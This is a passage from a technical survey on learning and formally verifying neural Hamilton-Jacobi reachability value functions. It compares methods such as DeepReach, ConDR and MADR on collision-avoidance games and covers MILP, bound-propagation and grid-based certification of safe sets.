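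The ConDR comparison measures the overlap of the unsafe sets. Air3D has a grid solution, and Air6D is the same game in absolute coordinates, so the true tube is known for both:

| System | Method | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe | Overlap with true tube | States with Vθ ≤ V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | DeepReach | 0.22% | 0.59% | 0.939 | 66% |
| Air3D | ConDR | 0.09% | 0.71% | 0.929 | 96% |
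| Air3D | MADR | 2.66% | 0.21% | 0.952 | 44% |
| Air6D | DeepReach | 1.23% | 0.32% | 0.950 | 47% |
| Air6D | ConDR | 0.06% | 0.65% | 0.924 | 99% |
| Air6D | MADR | 1.96% | 0.40% | 0.933 | 53% |

ConDR has the fewest false-safe states and the lowest overlap on both systems, because its tube is about 8% larger than the true one. The difference in false-safe states is clear in six dimensions but less clear in three, where four of ConDR's five training runs had no false-safe states and the average comes entirely from the fifth.

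MADR may have been undertrained. On Air6D, Givens and colleagues used 15,000 epochs and 500 labelled states per refinement stage, while Teoh and colleagues used 150,000 epochs and a dataset of 20,000 states for their six-dimensional game. Combining ConDR and MADR gave fewer false-safe states than MADR alone on both systems, but more than ConDR alone.

A simpler way to reduce false-safe states is to raise DeepReach's threshold after training. Givens and colleagues adjusted each method's threshold until at most 1% of the unsafe states were false-safe. On Air3D, the unsafe set then took up 8.82% of the state space for ConDR and 9.00% for DeepReach. On Air6D, the figures were 7.63% for ConDR and 7.60% for DeepReach, so in six dimensions DeepReach with a shifted threshold did as well as ConDR by this measure. Choosing the shift this way requires knowing the true tube, which is rarely available.

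Jang and Xiao found something similar for a car among disc-shaped obstacles. They raised each threshold using simulated trajectories, as Lin and Bansal do. DeepReach, with a separate network trained for 48 minutes on each scene, then recovered 99.5% of the true safe set, compared with 99.4% for their one-sided network. However, their network handles new obstacle layouts without retraining.

Jang and Xiao also trained the same network on the ordinary two-sided residual. This version missed 0.69% of the safe set, compared with 0.89% for the one-sided version, but about 0.04% of states were false-safe and up to 0.14% of simulated runs collided. The one-sided version had no false-safe states and no collisions in those tests, although they do not claim that it is formally sound.

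### Collisions, collapse and model error

Givens and colleagues next used each network as a least-restrictive filter, with 400 starting states per training run. In the two aircraft games, the starting states were known to be safe, and the adversary followed the gradient of a separately trained DeepReach network. The nine-dimensional system of three cooperating vehicles and the 13-dimensional quadrotor avoiding a cylinder have no adversary. Their starting states were some distance from the failure set but not known to be safe.

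| System | Collisions without a filter | DeepReach | ConDR | MADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 17.2% |
| Air6D | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% | 11.3% |
| Three vehicles, 9 dimensions | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 dimensions | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% | 7.9% |

ConDR had the fewest collisions on every system and usually intervened about as often as the others. On the quadrotor, it intervened on 1.4% of time steps, compared with 0.6% for DeepReach and 1.2% for MADR.

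ConDR still performs poorly on Air6D. It misclassified only 0.06% of unsafe states as safe, yet 7.8% of runs from safe starting states ended in a collision. Such rare misclassification does not obviously explain the collisions, so the controls taken from the gradient are a likelier cause. An exact subsolution would rule out these collisions from states with a positive value.

Givens and colleagues also tested the parts of ConDR separately on Air3D, against an adversary that always turns towards the evader. Adding only the new output form to DeepReach reduced collisions from 4.6% to 1.9% and raised the overlap from 0.939 to 0.963. Removing that form from the full method increased collisions to 9.0%, so much of ConDR's benefit depends on it.

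With the output form and only the first loss, the network classified every state as unsafe. Collisions rose to 34.8%, about twice the 17.8% without any filter. The filter was always in control, but the network's gradient gave it no useful direction. Adding the second loss restored the overlap to 0.919. In the complete method, the margin of ε = 0.02 reduced the share of states with a positive residual from 26% to 1.2% and removed the last collisions. It also lowered the overlap from 0.962 to 0.929.

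The margin can also compensate for errors in the model. If r ≤ −ε everywhere under the modelled dynamics, and the true Hamiltonian differs from the modelled one by at most ε at the learned gradient, then the true residual is at most zero and Vθ is still a subsolution for the real system. In the one-dimensional example, V_ε is exactly the value function for a disturbance of up to 1 + ε instead of 1.

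To test this, Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster by a fraction M and the evader slower by the same fraction, without telling the filter. They trained networks with ε from 0 to 0.10. Collision rates stayed roughly level until M reached about ε and then rose. A larger ε also reduced the overlap roughly in proportion. The match between M and ε is specific to these games. Changing the speeds alters the Hamiltonian by up to M(v_e + v_p)|p|, so faster aircraft or a steeper value function would reduce the tolerated M.

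### Why the sampled residual bound is not a proof

To apply the corollary, Givens and colleagues needed a limit on the residual. They sampled 200,000 pairs of state and time for each network and recorded by how much each pair violated either subsolution condition:

| System | Violations, DeepReach | Violations, ConDR | Violations, MADR | Sampled bound δ, ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | 25% | 1% | 49% | 0.004 |
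| Air6D | 52% | 3% | 50% | 0.033 |
| Three vehicles, 9 dimensions | 49% | 3% | 48% | 0.054 |
| Quadrotor, 13 dimensions | 49% | 3% | 48% | 0.158 |

If small errors fall equally often on either side of zero, about half of them will be violations. The percentages therefore show that ConDR changed the direction of the error, but they give little information about its size.

The bound δ is the 198,137th smallest of the 200,000 violations. An argument from conformal prediction shows, with 99.9% confidence, that the violation is at most δ on at least 99% of the domain. The corollary requires that bound at every point, but the samples don't limit the violation on the remaining 1%. In 13 dimensions, a region that small can still span most of every coordinate's range.

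A higher percentage would not close the gap, because random samples can still miss thin strips like those in the smoothed version of the false solution W = y − min(τ, |x|).

A proof would need a solver to show that r ≤ δ everywhere. The networks in these tests have three layers of 512 units, while CARe's checks with dReal took hours for a network with a single hidden layer of 16 units.

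## Verifying the safe set without bounding the value error

Residual bounds certify a safe set by showing that the learned value is close to the true value or below it. But a safety filter needs only the set of safe states, and a solver can check that set directly, even when the learned values are far from the true ones.

### Two conditions on a set

Let W be any function of the state, such as a trained network, and let x⁺ again be the state one time step after x. Suppose that two statements hold at every state x with W(x) > 0:

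1. The margin l(x) is positive.
2. Some control gives W(x⁺) > 0, whatever the disturbance does.

From any such state, the system can then avoid failure forever. The first statement implies that the state is outside the failure set. The second implies that some control leads to another state with W > 0, where both statements apply again, so the result follows by induction. Control theorists call a set with the second property invariant.

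Certification depends only on the sign of W, so it can succeed even when W is far from V. For example, if x⁺ = x + u with |u| ≤ 0.1 and l = 1 − |x|, setting u = 0 keeps the state still, so V = 1 − |x|. The function W = 1000 · (0.9 − |x|) meets both conditions and certifies every state with |x| < 0.9. Its value error at the origin is 899, and an error bound of that size would certify only the states with |x| < 0.001.

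Checking the second condition also reveals errors that can exist even when the residual is small. On the trolley, the earlier function −1 + 0.01x, capped at 1, fails the condition at 100.5 metres, because the next state is at 99.5 metres, where the function is negative. The discounted value with γ = 0.99 fails in the same way at 69 metres. A state is either in the set or outside it, so no error accumulates from step to step.

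The check compares W at two states without differentiating it, so kinks in W do not limit it as they limit two-sided residual bounds. This makes ReLU networks, which performed poorly in DeepReach, a convenient choice.

A discrete-time check does not cover the moments between steps. Suppose the model gives the exact state at each step, the state moves at speed F or less, and l has slope at most 1. Between two steps that are Δt apart, the margin can dip by at most F · Δt/2 below the lower of its two end values. Requiring l > F · Δt/2 in the first condition therefore keeps the margin positive between steps. For a vehicle at 10 metres per second and steps of 0.1 seconds, this adds half a metre to the required clearance.

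A function that is negative everywhere passes this check too, so the size of the set still matters.

### Why one proposed control is enough

The second condition contains a maximum over controls, but proving that a maximum is positive takes only one positive value. Let f now denote the discrete-time step, and let a controller π propose a control π(x) at each state. Without a disturbance,

W(f(x, π(x))) ≤ max (over u) of W(f(x, u))

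If the left side is positive, so is the right side, however poor the proposed control is. Checking a two-sided residual is harder because it also requires an upper bound on the maximum, which must hold for every control.

Fixing the controller also simplifies the solver's task. The solver searches for a state with W(x) > 0 and W(f(x, π(x))) ≤ 0, instead of having to show that every state has a suitable control. If no such state exists, the condition holds. With a disturbance, the solver searches for a state and a disturbance that together take the system out of the set, which adds variables but doesn't change the type of problem.

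In return, the set can contain only states that π itself keeps safe. A car at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and 50 metres if it brakes at half that rate. If π brakes at the lower rate, no choice of W can certify distances between 25 and 50 metres. Letting the solver choose among several controllers at each state can recover some of the excluded states.

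### Training a network until it passes

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, train networks to meet these conditions for systems with a fixed controller and no disturbance. They use the opposite sign convention, so a value of zero or less means safe. Each value network has two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units. When the dynamics or the margin function is nonlinear, they fit a ReLU network to it and verify the conditions using the fitted version.

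Every part of the problem is then piecewise linear, so each condition becomes a mixed-integer linear program, or MILP. This is a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Take a ReLU unit with input z and output y = max(0, z), where z lies between a < 0 and b > 0. With a switch s that is 0 or 1, the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z − a(1 − s), y ≤ b · s

force y = z when s = 1 and y = 0 when s = 0. Once the solver has fixed every switch, an ordinary linear program remains.

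For the invariance condition, the solver needs the value network at both x and x⁺ and, for nonlinear systems, the dynamics network. Together these contain 192 ReLU units, so there are up to 2¹⁹² combinations of active and inactive units. The solver discards large groups of combinations at a time, but its running time still depends largely on how many actually occur.

Training starts from the discounted backup with γ = 0.9, which tends to overstate the safe set. A gradient-based search then looks for counterexamples in batches, and further training removes any it finds. The solver runs only when this search finds no more, because each solver call returns at most one counterexample. If the solver finds one, training resumes.

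Yang and colleagues add three techniques to this loop. The first speeds up the search for counterexamples, most of which lie near the edge of the learned set. An ordinary gradient search moves straight toward the edge and gets stuck there. Their version turns as it approaches, so it can move along the edge. In a cart-pole balancing task, this cut training time after the initial stage from 4,590 seconds to 83.

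Training on counterexamples removes states from the set, sometimes all of them, and the second technique keeps the set from shrinking this way. A state outside the set can safely be added if its margin is positive and its next state is already inside, so training raises W at such states. This increased the certified share from 1.4% to 40% on the pole task and from 0% to 40% on a six-dimensional robot arm. Raising W at random states did equally well on the arm but reached only 21% on the pole task.

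The third technique makes networks easier to verify by penalising those in which nearby states activate different ReLU units. It reduced the number of linear pieces by a factor of about five in the dynamics networks and four in the value networks. For a simple vehicle with three state variables, the time for the final check fell from 2,598 seconds to 12. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights, did almost as well on that task and was faster on three of the nine tasks.

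With all three techniques, the method produced a verified network on every task in the benchmark. The certified share is the fraction of states in the set among those from which the fixed controller stays safe for 100 steps:

| Task | State variables | Training after the initial stage (s) | Final check (s) | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 29 | 0.5 | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 31 | 3.9 | 96% |
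| Unicycle | 3 | 175 | 12 | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 185 | 1.4 | 75% |
| Quadrotor | 4 | 55 | 2.9 | 91% |
| Cart pole | 4 | 83 | 172 | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | 322 | 48 | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 334 | 312 | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 854 | 5.5 | 40% |

These times are for an eight-core desktop processor. CARe needed hours for a smaller network with two state variables, but it proved a bound on the value and not just the safety of a set. The benchmark goes up to six state variables, which is about the limit for grid methods. The certified share is relative to the chosen controller, so the 94% for the double integrator may be less than 94% of the states that the best control could keep safe.

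On the robot dog task, an earlier unverified network classified a state as safe, but the robot then violated the constraint. The verified network classified every state on that trajectory as unsafe.

For nonlinear tasks, the proof applies to the fitted dynamics. If the fitted model's next state is wrong by at most e, and W has slope at most K, then requiring W > K · e at the predicted next state would keep W positive at the true next state. Yang and colleagues leave the model error to future work. The solver also checks only states inside a box, so the induction requires the next state to stay inside that box.

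### Finding regions of counterexamples

A gradient search can miss entire regions where a condition fails, and the solver then has to find the remaining counterexamples one by one. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* instead locates these regions with randomised decision trees. It samples states, labels those that violate either condition, and fits the trees to the labels. Each tree divides the state space into boxes. The method draws new states from the boxes that the trees agree contain violations, and checks each state exactly before training on it. The trees only guide training, so a MILP solver still has to prove that both conditions hold.

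The experiments include a new run of Yang and colleagues' method, with equal tuning budgets and three runs per task. RoboRacer is a model car that has to avoid obstacles, described by four state variables:

| Task | Certified share, gradient search | Certified share, regions | Total time, gradient search (s) | Total time, regions (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 | 108 |
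| Unicycle | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 | 1,287 |
| Cart pole | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 | 1,970 |
| Robot arm | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 | 1,732 |
| RoboRacer | none | 61.6% | over 9,000 | 1,729 |

The certified share clearly increases on the robot arm and RoboRacer. On the other three tasks, the differences are small, and on the cart pole the region is slightly smaller, perhaps because boxes fit its curved boundaries poorly. The time savings are less certain. For the unicycle and the robot arm, the standard deviation of the gradient search's time is larger than its mean. On all four shared tasks, even the new method took longer than Yang and colleagues reported for their own method, for instance 1,970 seconds against 255 on the cart pole. The tuning favoured larger regions and fewer solver calls over speed, and the two papers may not time the same stages.

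A verified set also gives a safety filter. At each step, the filter applies the ordinary controller's action if the next state stays in the set, and otherwise applies π's action. By induction, the state never leaves the set. The filter never uses the gradient of W, so it can still be safe when that gradient is badly wrong. The proof assumes that the fitted model of π's behaviour is exact inside the set.

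In five simulated RoboRacer runs, the ordinary controller collided every time, π collided in four and the filter in none. The certificate covers only starts inside the set and assumes a corridor of constant width and no steering delay, so the collisions under π do not contradict it. The simulation included a delay of 0.11 seconds and errors in the perceived corridor. The filter also braked when the predicted state fell outside the set, although braking was not part of the verified controller. The runs therefore do not show how much of the improvement came from the certificate.

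### Propagating bounds through the network

A bound-propagation verifier can handle sines, products and smooth activations directly, whereas a MILP solver needs everything to be piecewise linear. The verifier therefore does not need a fitted model when the dynamics have a formula. Liu used one such verifier, α,β-CROWN, to check residuals, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply it to other control problems.

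To prove that a function is positive on a box, the verifier places each operation between two linear functions. For a ReLU unit with input z between a < 0 and b > 0,

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a)

for any α between 0 and 1. Working backwards from the output, the verifier combines such inequalities into one linear lower bound on the whole function. The minimum of a linear function over a box is at a corner and is easy to compute. If it is positive, the verifier has finished with that box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and tries again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

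Unlike interval arithmetic, linear bounds track how quantities depend on one another. For example, suppose we want a lower bound on max(0, z) − z/2 for z between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately and gives −0.5. With α = 1/2, the linear lower bound on the first term is z/2, which cancels the second term and gives the true minimum, 0.

The verifier accepts only boxes, but the invariance condition applies to the set where W > 0. In such cases, the tutorial requires every state x in a surrounding box to satisfy either W(x) ≤ 0 or W(f(x, π(x))) > 0. A small box passes if one of these alternatives holds throughout it. Additional controllers can supply further alternatives. For continuous-time systems, where the conditions involve the gradient of W, the verifier can include the gradient calculation in the function it bounds.

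The boundary of the set is the hardest part to verify. Suppose π holds the state still, so W(x⁺) = W(x). The set is invariant, but W takes both signs in any box that crosses the boundary, so the verifier can show neither that the whole box is outside the set nor that every state in it moves into the set. It can keep splitting such boxes forever. To avoid this, π has to push the state inwards near the boundary. If each step raises W by 0.01 and W has slope 1, boxes near the boundary have to be about 0.01 wide. Covering a boundary that crosses the unit cube then takes roughly a hundred boxes in two dimensions, a million in four and ten billion in six. If the verifier runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

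It is unclear which kind of verifier is better for these problems. Yang and colleagues chose MILP because they expect it to be faster for small networks with few inputs, but according to the tutorial, MILP scales poorly because it makes little use of GPUs. In the enumeration experiments, MILP and α,β-CROWN certified similar regions for the pendulum, but the comparison includes training iterations, not verification times.

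### Certifying the neighbourhood of one state

Verifying a whole set in advance takes much more computation as the dimension grows. In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) instead certify a small ball of states around a given state, accounting for disturbances. They study the reach-avoid problem, in which the system must reach a target without failing first.

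Let r(x) be positive inside the target. If a trajectory stops at step t, its score is the smaller of γᵗ · r(x_t) and the lowest γˢ · l(x_s) over the steps s ≤ t. The value is the score at the best stopping time under the best control and the worst disturbance. It satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max{ r(x), γ · max (over u) min (over d) of V(x⁺) } }

The right-hand side is a contraction with factor γ. For any γ below 1, the value is positive exactly when the control can reach the target safely.

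The discount can also remove jumps in the value. Consider

x⁺ = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d), |u| ≤ 1, |d| ≤ 0.5

with the target at x < −1 and failure at x ≤ −2. From just below x = 0.5, the control can bring the state to the target. At 0.5, the disturbance can hold it in place. The undiscounted value therefore drops from about 0.5 to −1.5 at that point, and a continuous network must be wrong nearby. Li and colleagues prove that if the dynamics increase distances by a factor of at most L per step, and γL < 1, the value is never steeper than the steeper of r and l. Here L = 1.01, so any γ below 0.990 is enough.

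As with the shrinking margin, a smaller γ pushes the values of slow but successful trajectories towards zero. Li and colleagues set γ to 0.95 in both their main experiments.

The certificate does not depend on the learned value. It uses only the learned controller, which can be far from optimal. Their first method simulates the controller without a disturbance and records the states and controls. It then considers the same controls from any start within a distance e₀, with disturbances of size at most D. If M limits how strongly the disturbance affects the next state, the distance from the recorded trajectory satisfies

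e_{t+1} ≤ L · e_t + M · D

If r at the recorded state for some step t is greater than e_t times the slope of r, every perturbed trajectory is in the target at step t. If l passes the same comparison at step t and every earlier step, none of these trajectories fails by step t. Passing both checks certifies every start in the ball against every allowed disturbance.

The distance can grow quickly. With L = 1.1, e₀ = 0.1 and M · D = 0.01, it reaches 0.74 after 15 steps and 3.4 after 30. The recorded controls also do not react to the disturbance, so the method can reject a state that a reacting controller would bring safely to the target.

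The second method uses second-order cone programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints and limits on the lengths of vectors. Standard solvers find their global minimum. The method bounds the possible states with linear inequalities, then minimises each target and safety condition over the resulting set. It is slower than the first method but usually less conservative, because it uses the conditions themselves instead of their slopes.

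Li and colleagues tested both methods on a race between two drones with 12 state variables and on a highway overtaking problem with 10. Under random disturbances, the controller succeeded from 88.9% of the states in the learned set for the drones and 99.2% for the highway. It succeeded from every tested state in the sets certified with cone programs. In hardware tests, the drone overtook its rival from all 50 certified starts. This result excludes a few crashes that Li and colleagues attributed to low batteries or tracking system failures.

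Both methods can certify a ball of radius 0.1 about ten times per second, which is fast enough to use while a system is running. The computation needed for one certificate grows only polynomially with the dimension, but covering a region can require a very large number of certificates. A regular grid of such balls over a unit cube in 12 dimensions needs about 10¹⁵ balls, which would take over three million years to certify at that rate.

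The guarantee ends when the system reaches the target. If the target is a verified invariant set, the system can remain safe from then on. A local certificate could then extend a smaller set that a MILP solver has verified.

### Upper and lower bounds on a grid

Invariance checks and local certificates can prove that a state is safe, but a failed check does not prove that the state is unsafe. *Computing Sound Lower and Upper Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) bounds the value from both sides, so it can also identify states from which no control succeeds. Ordinary grid solvers do not provide such bounds, so the grid solutions used as ground truth can be slightly too high or too low.

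The method divides the state space into cells. For each cell and each control, it uses the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics to find every cell that the next state could be in. The constants of l and r give the lowest and highest values of each within a cell, written here as l_low, l_high, r_low and r_high. For a cell c with possible next cells c⁺, the two bounds satisfy

V_low(c) = min{ l_low(c), max{ r_low(c), γ · max (over u) min (over c⁺) of V_low(c⁺) } }

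V_high(c) = min{ l_high(c), max{ r_high(c), γ · max (over u) max (over c⁺) of V_high(c⁺) } }

Both equations take a maximum over controls, so leaving out some controls can only lower the two bounds. The lower bound remains valid, but the upper bound may fall below the true value.

For example, let x⁺ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1 and failure at |x| ≥ 0.8, and suppose the calculation checks only u = −1 and u = +1. Both controls lead from the origin to failure, although u = 0 would keep the system safe forever. The lower bound only fails to certify the origin as safe, but the supposed upper bound wrongly implies that it is unsafe.

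Tabbara and colleagues therefore prove that V_low > 0 guarantees success even when the calculation includes only a finite selection of controls. Their proof that V_high ≤ 0 rules out success requires the system to have finitely many controls and the calculation to include them all. Padding could extend this result to continuous controls, as it did for sampled disturbances. If every control lies within h of a sampled one, adding the next states reachable by changing the sampled control by up to h would restore a valid upper bound.

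The method computes both bounds by starting from the bounds on l and lowering them with repeated backups. The upper bound remains valid if the backups stop early, because every iterate is above the limit. The lower bound may then be too high, but subtracting γδ/(1 − γ) is enough to correct it, where δ is the largest drop in the last round. With δ = 0.001, the correction is 0.019 for γ = 0.95 and 0.099 for γ = 0.99.

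The discounted lower bound also limits the time to reach the target. A trajectory that succeeds after t steps has a score of at most γᵗ times the largest value of r_low. If that largest value is 0.5 and γ = 0.95, a state with a lower bound of 0.2 can reach the target within 18 steps.

The formulation is in discrete time and has no disturbance, but both bounds would stay valid if the next cells included every cell that a disturbance could lead to. To save computation, Tabbara and colleagues split only the cells that the two bounds leave undecided. These cells lie mostly near the boundary of the set, but their number still grows exponentially with the dimension, which limits the approach to systems with few state variables.
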